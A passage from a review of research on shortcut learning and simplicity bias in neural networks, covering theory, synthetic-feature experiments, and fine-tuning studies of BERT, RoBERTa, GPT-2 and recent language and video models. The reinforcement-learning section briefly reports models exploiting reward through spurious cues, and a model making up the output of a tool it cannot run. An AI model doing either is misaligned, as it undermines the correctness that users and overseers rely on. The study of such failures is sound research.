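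Cross-entropy also makes the later correction much slower. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed a two-feature model like the one above, with a target that is always right and a shortcut that is wrong in a minority of examples. The shortcut's contribution relative to the target's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The stronger the shortcut's correlation with the label, the more slowly this contribution shrinks. In the first steps, all examples have similar errors, so the majority dominates the updates and the weights come to reflect the correlation. By the time the counterexamples could reverse this, the gradients are very small. If the two features have the same scale, as in their simplest case, the model still classifies the counterexamples correctly, but its remaining reliance on the shortcut can cause errors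 later if the shortcut appears more strongly than it did in training.

### Features that the network has to build

In these linear models, both features are available from the start, either as inputs or as fixed directions in the network. Real features often have to be computed first. For example, to find the subject of a verb, a network has to combine information from several words, and a weighted sum of the words alone is not enough.

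LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study the simplest case of this kind. The input is a long string of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry predicts the label on its own, so the network has to build the target feature from both. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label in most examples. They analyse a two-layer network with both layers trained under cross-entropy, without assuming lazy training.

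In the first phase, the target and the shortcut both grow exponentially, and the shortcut does not yet slow the target's growth. The shortcut has a large head start because it correlates with the label directly. In the second phase, the shortcut is strong enough to classify most examples with confidence, which exponentially suppresses the target's growth. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, when counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the target if there were no shortcut. The target also stayed suppressed in a simulation with 100 entries per input and 10% counterexamples.

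In simulations with a larger share of counterexamples, one group of the network's neurons picked up the target at around step 500, while another kept the shortcut. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the easy feature's contribution eventually falls to zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and their proof that the target overtakes the shortcut covers only an idealised single neuron.

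Theorists don't agree on how general these results are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that in lazy training, the model initially learns the shortcut faster than the target if the shortcut is stronger even after a discount for the examples in which it misleads. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that the long-run outcome depends on noise. In its analysis, training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours features that are always correct. LaBonte and Muthukumar also used random batches and the shortcut still dominated, but their theory requires large batches, and their simulations used 5,000 examples per batch. Both results may therefore be right.

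### How pre-training changes the price of a feature

The models discussed so far start from zero or from small random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect of this difference in a diagonal linear network, a two-layer network in which each feature has its own path from input to output. Each feature's coefficient in the output is essentially the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. The size of each weight affects how fast the other changes, so the network learns a feature faster when that feature's weights are already large.

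Pre-training increases the weights of the features that its task requires. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues reset the second layer and rebalance the first so that every coefficient is zero again, but the features that pre-training used keep larger first-layer weights. They then train the network until it fits the fine-tuning data exactly. Usually many sets of coefficients would do this, and the network reaches the set with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for giving feature *d* a coefficient *z* is

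q(z) = (√k_d / 4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k_d) + (2z/√k_d) × arcsinh(2z/√k_d)]

k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ²]²

Here β_d is the feature's coefficient after pre-training, *c* is the overall size of the network's weights before pre-training, and γ is the value the second-layer weights are reset to. λ measures the relative starting sizes of the two layers, from −1, when the second layer dominates, to 1, when the first does.

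Using a feature incurs a penalty. With c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is as follows.

| | Pre-trained weight 1 | Unused in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| √k_d | 2.002 | 0.004 |
| 2z/√k_d | 0.999 | 500 |
| arcsinh(2z/√k_d) | 0.881 | 6.908 |
| Price | about 0.23 | about 2.95 |

The penalty for the unused feature is almost 13 times as large, which can reverse the result of the two-weight model. Suppose again that both features match every label and that the easy one has scale 3, but that pre-training has given the hard one a weight of 1 and left the easy one unused. The total penalty is then lowest when the hard feature contributes about 0.96 of the output and the easy one about 0.04. If pre-training had used only the easy feature instead, the hard one would contribute almost nothing. This may be why real agreement was easier for BERT than agreement with the nearest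 noun.

### Lazy and rich fine-tuning

How much pre-training matters depends on how the network learns during fine-tuning. Unlike lazy training, rich training, or feature learning, changes the network's internal features. In a talk on the theory, Dominé (2026) says that a lazy network spreads its solution over a dense set of features, while a rich one relies on a sparse set. Anguita and colleagues find four regimes, which differ in whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich and whether it favours pre-trained features.

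| Regime | Penalty | Typical conditions | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, independent of pre-training | sum of the coefficients' sizes | λ near −1, γ near 0 | picks a few features, whether or not pre-training used them |
| II. Lazy, dependent on pre-training | sum of squared coefficients, each divided by the size of its pre-trained weight | c near 0, λ near 1 | reuses pre-trained features with little change |
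| III. Lazy, independent of pre-training | sum of squared coefficients | c or γ very large | spreads over many features and gains nothing from pre-training |
| IV. Rich, dependent on pre-training | between I and II | intermediate λ, with small c and γ | picks a few features, mostly pre-trained ones |

Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't have both the strongest possible preference for using only a few features and the strongest possible preference for pre-trained ones. Regime IV is a compromise between the two. In their comparison, regime II generalised best when the fine-tuning task needed exactly the features that pre-training had used, regime IV when it needed only some of them, and a setting close to regime I when it needed entirely new ones.

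The formula for the penalty has been proved for diagonal linear networks. The predictions of how well each regime generalises are less certain because they rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for problems with very many variables. The method isn't rigorous in general, but later proofs have confirmed its results in several related problems, and its predictions here agreed with simulations of the same networks.

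The bigger limitation is that a diagonal linear network can't build a new feature out of old ones, so the theory has no counterpart to the XOR problem. Resetting the second layer resembles giving BERT a new output layer for each task, but developers usually keep the output layer when they fine-tune a chat model. Anguita and colleagues also tried the same settings on a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, which they pre-trained on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned on two others. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved results after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, though not always in a consistent order. The same change generally helped a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on arithmetic tasks. In both experiments, the researchers didn't control how many features the tasks shared.

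None of these fine-tuning tasks contained a deliberate shortcut. The penalty also does not depend on whether a feature is the target or a spurious one, so pre-training lowers the penalty for any feature it has used, including any shortcut that helped the model predict its pre-training data.

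## When does an easier feature hide a more reliable one?

According to the theories above, a network can keep relying on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the labels better. To test this, researchers have to control how reliable each feature is and how hard it is to learn. They can rarely do that with ordinary text or photographs, so they build artificial datasets. This also lets them decide what the features are, which is useful because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

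Most of these experiments train networks from scratch. They show what happens when two features compete from the first step of training, so they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning.

### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two standard image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on subsets of these images. Before and after training, they used linear probes to test which features they could read from the upper layers.

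Colour, shape and texture were all decodable even when the networks still had random weights, with colour the most decodable and texture the least. Hermann and Lampinen then made two features redundant, for example by making every triangle red and every trapezoid orange, so that either colour or shape alone was enough to predict every label. In both networks, the feature that had been more decodable before training was much more decodable afterwards, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. They trained the probes on images in which the features varied independently, so a probe for shape could not succeed by using colour.

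Training sometimes suppressed the less favoured feature, leaving it less decodable than it had been with random weights. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's layers when colour and shape each predicted every label. It also happened to features unrelated to the task.

The more reliable feature did better when the other was sometimes wrong. In another set of images, one feature always matched the label and the other matched it at varying rates. Training always made the fully reliable feature more decodable, even when the other matched the label 90% of the time.

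These image experiments measured decodability and not use. They don't show how much the networks' decisions depended on shape.

### A rule that is right 90% of the time

Hermann and Lampinen measured both in a simpler task. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the second half contained an XOR feature, which depends on whether two digits differ. The XOR feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the easy feature's reliability varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and tested its reliance on each feature by making the other one uninformative.

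The two features made their errors independently, so when they disagree, the best guess is whatever the more reliable one indicates. A perfect classifier would therefore follow XOR until the easy feature's reliability reached 90%, but the network already preferred the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time. Its reliance shifted gradually, and Hermann and Lampinen give no exact crossover point. When the easy feature was right 65% of the time, the network did learn XOR, but used it less than 80% of the time.

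The small training set may explain part of this. With only 256 examples, a tenth of which contradict the XOR rule, the network may never have learned the rule well enough to be right 90% of the time. If the rule as it learned it was right less than 80% of the time, an easy feature with 80% reliability was more reliable.

A linear probe might miss an XOR feature that the network encodes nonlinearly, so Hermann and Lampinen also trained probes with a hidden layer of 64 units on a larger set of 2,048 examples. These probes did only slightly better than linear ones, and their accuracy on the XOR feature also fell as the easy feature became more reliable. But probes could still decode individual digits from the last hidden layer with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature those digits belonged to was uninformative. The network had kept some of the information needed to compute the XOR feature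 but had not combined it.

Hermann and Lampinen call this suppression too, but masking is a better term because the easy feature kept the network from building the harder XOR feature. The XOR feature was not decodable from the untrained network either, so there was nothing to suppress.

### Ignoring a rule that is always right

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used training sets large enough for the network to learn the hard feature on its own. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. For one number, all positive examples lay on one side of zero and all negative examples on the other, so a single cut separated them. For each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the smallest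 number of linear pieces the decision boundary needs.

To test which numbers the network relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them among the test examples, so that the shuffled numbers kept their usual values but were no longer related to the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the network's score from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance). Shuffling all 49 complex numbers left the score at 1.0 and barely changed the raw outputs, so the network stayed about as confident as before. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers and one simple one. When they removed the simple number, networks trained on just as many examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

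The easy feature didn't have to be linear. When a five-band number competed with seven-band numbers, the networks used only the five-band one. Shah and colleagues found a similar result with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

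Shah and colleagues next made the simple number less reliable. It carried no information in 10% of examples, so a classifier that used it alone could reach about 95% accuracy. The other 49 numbers, with seven bands each, still determined every label. The researchers trained six networks on 40,000 examples and tried 180 combinations of training settings for each. The best versions scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and all of them relied only on the simple number.

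The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the examples that they could not classify from the simple number alone. The two-weight model cannot memorise examples this way. Retraining from other random starting weights didn't help either. On a noisier version of the data, separately trained networks made the same mistakes, and averaging up to ten of them left accuracy at 75%.

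This is the clearest demonstration that a network can ignore a feature that is always right. But Shah and colleagues designed the banded numbers as an extreme case to bring out the effect, and they only conjecture that it holds more widely.

### Changing how easy a feature is

Lovering and colleagues compared features that differed in many ways besides extractability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, instead changed how easily a network could extract a feature (its *availability*) and kept the feature's reliability (its *predictivity*) fixed.

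Hermann and colleagues' basic dataset has two underlying numbers, a target and a shortcut, and the sign of each predicts the label. The target's sign matches the label 90% of the time. To make a 100-number input, they multiply each underlying number by a scale, place it along its own random direction, and add the two resulting vectors. A larger scale makes a feature more available without making it more accurate.

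Because neither feature is perfect and the two are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

where reliance compares how closely the decisions follow the shortcut with how closely they follow the target, over a grid of 900 test points. The bias runs from −1 to 1, and one of their example networks had a bias of 0.53 towards the shortcut.

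When two features were equally reliable, an eight-layer network favoured the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, it favoured the larger-scale feature (the shortcut) even though the other feature (the target) was more reliable. For a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the target's scale, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were almost unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

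This is consistent with the two-weight model. That model is linear and favours the feature with the larger scale, but the preference lasts only when both features match every label. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature mismatches some labels, so there is one best linear solution, and a linear network reaches it if it trains long enough.

They also derive a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of nonlinear unit. Such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the target when

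a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

Here *a* is a feature's scale, and μ, which increases with reliability, is the distance of the feature's average from zero within each class. The subscripts *s* and *c* stand for the shortcut and the target. Reliabilities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so with a 90% target, an 85% shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the target's scale. A 60% shortcut, with μ of 0.25, needs about five times the target's scale. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so the rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

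In images, the area a feature covers had a similar effect to scale. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied on it too much, even when it was less reliable. They also used photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, where the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background or removing the background's colour all made the network rely more on the bird. These changes are good evidence that availability affects which feature a network uses, at least in image recognition.

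### When a network has to compute both features

A network can use a hard feature even when an easier one leaves little trace of it in the network's activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network with two separate outputs, one for the value of a single binary digit and the other for whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to do both perfectly on new inputs, so neither feature kept it from learning the other.

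Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one, and its contribution kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

Learning order caused part of the gap, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest seems to arise because a complicated rule can be computed in many ways, which produce different intermediate results. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four digits.

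This matters for researchers who study a network through the directions in which its activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Anyone who looked only at the top two might conclude that the network ignored the hard feature. Comparing whole networks was also misleading, because two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

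Lampinen and colleagues got the right result by intervening on the activations. They took the average difference between activations with the hard feature present and absent, and added or subtracted a multiple of it. This could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature for every input without changing its answer about the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because it accounted for less of the variation in the activations.

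Probes can therefore mislead, because a decodable feature may have no effect on the output, as the work on BERT showed, and a feature that the output depends on may account for little of the activity. A probe can sometimes read a feature very accurately even if the feature explains little variation, so these problems don't overturn Hermann and Lampinen's image results. But they are a reason to give more weight to their digit task and to Shah and colleagues' shuffling tests, which measured behaviour.

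The imbalance also affects later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The original network had learned both, but its activations represented the easy feature at a larger scale. A larger scale also produced a bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. A pre-trained model could pass a preference to a fine-tuned model in this way.

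Easy features do not always dominate. ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour in one set of images, although they had learned colour first. The small digit network ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when it was trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

### Five meanings of "easy"

These studies and the work on extractability do not use the same measure of difficulty.

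| An easy feature is one that | Depends on the network's starting weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| a probe can read before training | yes | can't rank features that are all highly decodable |
| needs few linear pieces in its decision boundary | no | ignores scale and pre-training |
| has a large scale or covers a large area | not for raw inputs | ignores how much computation the feature needs |
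| the network learns early | yes | also reflects how well the feature matches the labels |
| has a low MDL | yes | changes with the amount of data |

The measures often agree, but not always. Lampinen and colleagues note that their odd-or-even feature is harder by several measures, since it needs a larger network, more training steps and more examples. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, however, both features needed only one linear piece. Shah and colleagues' measure would therefore rank them as equally simple, but the network strongly favoured the one with the larger scale. A measure based only on the input also can't explain why real subject-verb agreement was easier for BERT than agreement with the nearest noun, whereas MDL can, because it depends on BERT's pre-training.

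For coloured shapes, how well a feature could be decoded before training predicted the outcome. Probe accuracy did not predict it for Lovering and colleagues' language models, probably because accuracy was high for nearly every feature, whereas decodability varied widely in the untrained image networks. For fine-tuning, decodability would have to be measured after pre-training, when it may already be close to its maximum for many features.

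Learning speed is the easiest of the five to measure in a real dataset. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model for about a third of a pass through the data and treating examples whose loss drops early as having an easy feature. But a network may learn a feature early either because the feature is simple or because it nearly always predicts the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased, so simplicity and reliability are hard to separate outside artificial data. On bird photographs, the same measure missed a shortcut that the network at first learned more slowly than the target. MDL avoids some of this confusion because the experimenter measures each feature separately, on labels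 that the feature predicts perfectly.

Some researchers judge how complex a trained network is by how much its output changes when they alter the input slightly. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) shows that such measures can't reliably distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

### Where masking is strong, weak or absent

Masking is strongest when an easy feature fits all or nearly all of the labels and the other feature is much harder. The usual training choices make little difference in that case. Shah and colleagues tried three optimizers, four kinds of nonlinear unit, dropout, penalties on large weights and different starting weight sizes, but none of these got their networks to use the complex features.

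The effect weakens as the easy feature becomes less reliable or the gap in difficulty narrows. Shape became more decodable even when colour agreed with it in 90% of images, whereas the banded numbers went unused when a simple feature was right 95% of the time. This may be because shape was already partly decodable before training, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

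What a network has already learned also affects which feature it uses. In the experiment closest to fine-tuning, having learned a hard feature gave only partial protection against a simpler one. Shah and colleagues first trained a network to rely only on seven-band features. They then replaced an input the network wasn't using with a simple feature that matched every label, and continued training. The network began to rely on the simple feature and used the banded ones less, even though its original solution was already accurate. It switched to the simple feature completely when they blended the trained weights with an equal or larger share of random ones before continuing.

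Hermann and colleagues also tried a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They froze it and trained only a new output layer to classify the birds. Pre-training helped, but the background still influenced the result, and changing the background's availability still changed how much the classifier relied on the bird.

Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear networks trained on two imperfect features. Networks also don't consistently favor one feature over others of equal difficulty, but a network may still leave some of them unused. When all 50 numbers had five bands, networks with different random starting weights relied on different numbers.

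A preference for easy features does no harm when the easy feature is the one the model should learn. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found that, on fine-tuning tasks in image recognition, models with a stronger preference for simple functions did better on images unlike their training data. Marty and colleagues also identified cases where training on less data helps, because it keeps a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable outside the training set.

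## Do these findings hold with more pre-training, reinforcement learning and recent models?

BERT is small, and most of the image networks in these experiments had no pre-training. Developers now pre-train much larger models on far more text. After supervised fine-tuning, they often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Any of these could change which feature is easiest for a model to use.

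### Models encode features long before they prefer them

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pre-training. They pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

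Each of their 20 tasks pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features are whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, whether the sentence has an adjective, whether it has an irregular past-tense verb, and whether it uses the control construction ("Sue is eager to sleep", not "Sue is likely to sleep"). The surface features are whether the sentence contains "the", whether it starts with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether it exceeds a certain length, and whether it is in title case.

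At first, the training data contain only "both" and "neither" sentences. Each test sentence has exactly one of the two features, so the test includes the t-only examples that Lovering and colleagues lacked for English. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. A model that requires both features labels every test sentence 0 and scores 0.

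Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone, to check that it could learn the feature when no other feature competed with it. Including these controls, they did 267 fine-tuning runs per model and 3,471 in total. Even the models pre-trained on 1 million words could learn the irregular verbs and the "-ing" verbs. Models pre-trained on at least 100 million words could generally learn all four linguistic features.

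But when a surface feature fitted the labels as well as a linguistic one, the 12 new models mostly used the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The preference therefore took between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pre-training to appear. That is more than ten times the text needed to learn all four features, and more than a thousand times the text needed for two of them.

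Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that fit only the linguistic feature. Models with more pre-training needed fewer of these sentences to change their behaviour.

| Words of pre-training | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic feature starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change is incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
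| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already partway there at 0% |

The exact threshold is uncertain because only one model was trained on 30 billion words. Its training data also included news and web text, while the other models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books.

The gap may arise because further pre-training keeps making a feature easier to learn long after the model first passes the control test. Like a probe's accuracy, the test shows whether a model can learn a feature but not how easily. This explanation fits the theory of Anguita and colleagues, in which a feature becomes easier to use the more pre-training has relied on it. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure how fast their models learned each feature, so the explanation remains untested. Their control test also let the whole network change, so some models may have learned a feature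 during the test itself.

The results varied a lot between feature pairs. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length even with no counterexamples, but it was very hard to stop them relying on title case. When the surface feature was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually ignored it, even though the word predicted every training label. When the choice was between irregular verbs and title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences to prefer the verb feature, and the models pre-trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

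There isn't one amount of pre-training after which models stop using shortcuts. Warstadt and colleagues point out that models like RoBERTa-base still rely on surface heuristics in natural language inference. They suggest that the right feature for that task combines grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and that models need more data to prefer it.

### When a reward replaces the label

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the extractability test with GPT-2 and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model had to continue the start of a film review, and a second model, trained to recognise sentiment, scored the result. Positive text earned a high reward when the prompt contained the target feature, and negative text did when it didn't.

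In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. As in the original experiments, Cruz and colleagues started with only "both" and "neither" prompts in the training data, then added s-only prompts. Without s-only prompts in training, models received more reward on s-only and t-only test prompts if the target was relatively easy to extract.

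The model also needed more evidence for harder targets before it earned a high reward on s-only prompts. It needed an s-only rate of 1% for the task Cruz and colleagues call *film_vs_movie*, 5% for the rating task, and 50% for *whitespace_count*.

The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. At that rate, only a quarter of the training prompts contain the target, so a model that always writes negative text is right three times out of four. On *whitespace_count*, the reward for "both" prompts fell sharply when the s-only rate was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would let it do well on s-only prompts without using the target.

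Results on t-only prompts were mixed. On the rating task, the reward rose with the s-only rate, suggesting that the model had learned the target. On the task with the easiest target, the reward was high from the start. On most of the other tasks, s-only examples did not teach the model what to do when the target appeared without the shortcut. It may have learned a separate response for each kind of prompt it had seen, or some other wrong rule. Lovering and colleagues could not rule out this kind of failure in their language test.

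Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, which they took as a sign that training had not converged. They consider leaving out such runs normal practice, since developers usually keep a fine-tuned model only if it beats the one they started with. But the correlation then covers only successful runs, and leaving out the failures could distort it if runs with hard targets fail more often.

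Theory gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to do better than supervised fine-tuning. *RM-R1* (2025) considers a supervised dataset in which developers have kept only high-quality answers. A shortcut may agree with nearly all of them, so switching to a better rule hardly reduces the error. Reinforcement learning covers a wider range of situations, where the better rule may earn a noticeably higher reward. This advantage disappears if the two rules give the same answer on every training prompt, or if the reward doesn't depend on which one the model follows.

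In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose a tool based on an irrelevant tag. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions that benefit from web search and 500 maths problems that benefit from a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. They put an irrelevant tag, such as "[WEB_INDEX_742]", in front of every factual question. When they added the tag to school maths problems after training, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so the extra searches would barely have lowered the reward, and someone who checked only the answers could easily have missed them.

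With a different cue, the effect was still clear when 80% of the training questions containing that cue were factual, but it mostly disappeared at 70%. There may be a threshold between these levels, but Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

Yang and colleagues also found that a cue can be very easy to detect and still have no effect. Putting the tag "[REFERENCE]" in front of factual questions later raised searches on school maths problems by 20.1 points, while "[CODE]" raised them by 0.0. The two tags are about equally easy to detect, but only "[REFERENCE]" has a meaning related to searching. Whether a model adopts a shortcut may therefore depend on how strongly it already associates the cue with the behaviour. The cue's extractability doesn't measure that association.

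Code-related tags on the maths problems did not produce a similar rise in Python use. The model had improved on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the maths, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only once the model has learned to use the tool well. Their conclusion is more of a hypothesis than a finding, because it rests on just two tools.

Sometimes a shortcut persists through training even though it lowers the model's reward. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose fine-tuning data is all public. In one of its maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. 65% of that dataset's answers use SymPy, a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing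 their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and made up the output, which lowered its accuracy. The model still did this after reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though that training rewards correct answers.

### Which features win in newer language models

Another set of experiments compared many more features, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent language model. The researchers paired 37 features of a passage, including its language, whether it contained code, its tone and whether it made false claims, in 663 ways. For each pair, they trained the model on passages in which the two features always went together. In one case, they trained it to separate code with Spanish text from English prose. When they then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language.

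A single number per feature, its strength, predicted most of the outcomes. The model's margin in favour of feature A over feature B, measured in log-odds, is roughly

margin(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

If A has strength 8 and B has strength 3 (invented values), the margin of 5 means the model favours A by odds of about 150 to 1. In fine-tuned models, the strengths correctly predicted which feature the model would favour in 92% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The strongest features included the passage's language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, so a developer who trains a model to detect lies could easily end up with one that detects something else.

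The researchers repeated the experiment with linear probes on the original model's activations, averaged over the passage. The probes also had a consistent ranking of features, but it matched the fine-tuned ranking only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.63. A probe's preference depended almost entirely on how much a feature changed the average activations. Fine-tuned models responded to small marks, such as an inserted string, much more strongly than that change would predict. Naming the feature to classify by in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model's preference towards that feature, but hardly changed the probe's.

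This counts against using an ordinary probe to predict the result of fine-tuning. It counts less against the MDL measure, because Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change while it learned each feature, and nobody measured MDL in these newer experiments. The position in the prompt where activations are measured also matters. The change in activations at the last word, where the model is about to answer, correlated at 0.85 with fine-tuned strength.

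Two other results are harder to explain with any measure that assigns each feature a fixed difficulty. When one class was confident, happy passages and the other was hedged, sad ones, the model learned mood. When the researchers swapped the pairing, making confident passages sad and hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. A ratio of two separately measured difficulties is the same in both cases, so it can't predict the switch. In the second result, when two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs used neither and gave nearly every passage the same label.

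The effect of counterexamples in these experiments depended on their number, not their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues varied the share in training sets of a fixed size, so number and share rose or fell together and their effects could not have been distinguished.

These results call for some caution. A person designed the experiments, but AI tools carried out much of the work, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They thought the overall story was about 80% likely to be right, and that at least one of the conclusions was probably wrong.

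### Answering questions about a video without the video

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about short videos. The target is what happens in the video, and the shortcut is any pattern in the wording of the question and options that reveals the answer. They removed every question that the base model answered correctly three times in a row without the video. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions from Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of simple actions, and tested it on other questions from that collection and on a separate benchmark, Perception Test.

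| Test | Model | With video | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | base | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 |
| Something-Something v2 | fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | base | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 |

On Something-Something v2, the model learned the shortcut and also gained more from the video than before. On Perception Test, its text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points while its accuracy with the video stayed the same. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had replaced some of the model's use of the video.

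That is plausible, but the difference between the two accuracies only indirectly measures how much the model uses the video. A model that can answer from the text alone may still rely on the video when it has one. The filtering also left questions that the base model tends to get wrong without the video, so some of the rise in text-only accuracy may be a return towards chance. This may explain part of the rise on Perception Test, but not the result on Something-Something v2, where the fine-tuned model was far above chance.

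Results on five other benchmarks were less uniform. Text-only accuracy rose on all five, while accuracy with the video rose on four and fell slightly on one. On AoTBench, accuracy rose slightly more with the video (11.8 points) than without it (10.9).

Shin and colleagues also show that the model did not need the shortcut to do well. They recorded the base model's activations on questions without the video and found the main directions of those activations in each layer. After each fine-tuning step, they removed the part of the weight change that responds to those directions. Accuracy on Something-Something v2 was 89.2%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but text-only accuracy rose by only 6.0 points instead of 30.5. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3%. Doing the same with an equal number of random directions made no difference.

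### What scale changes

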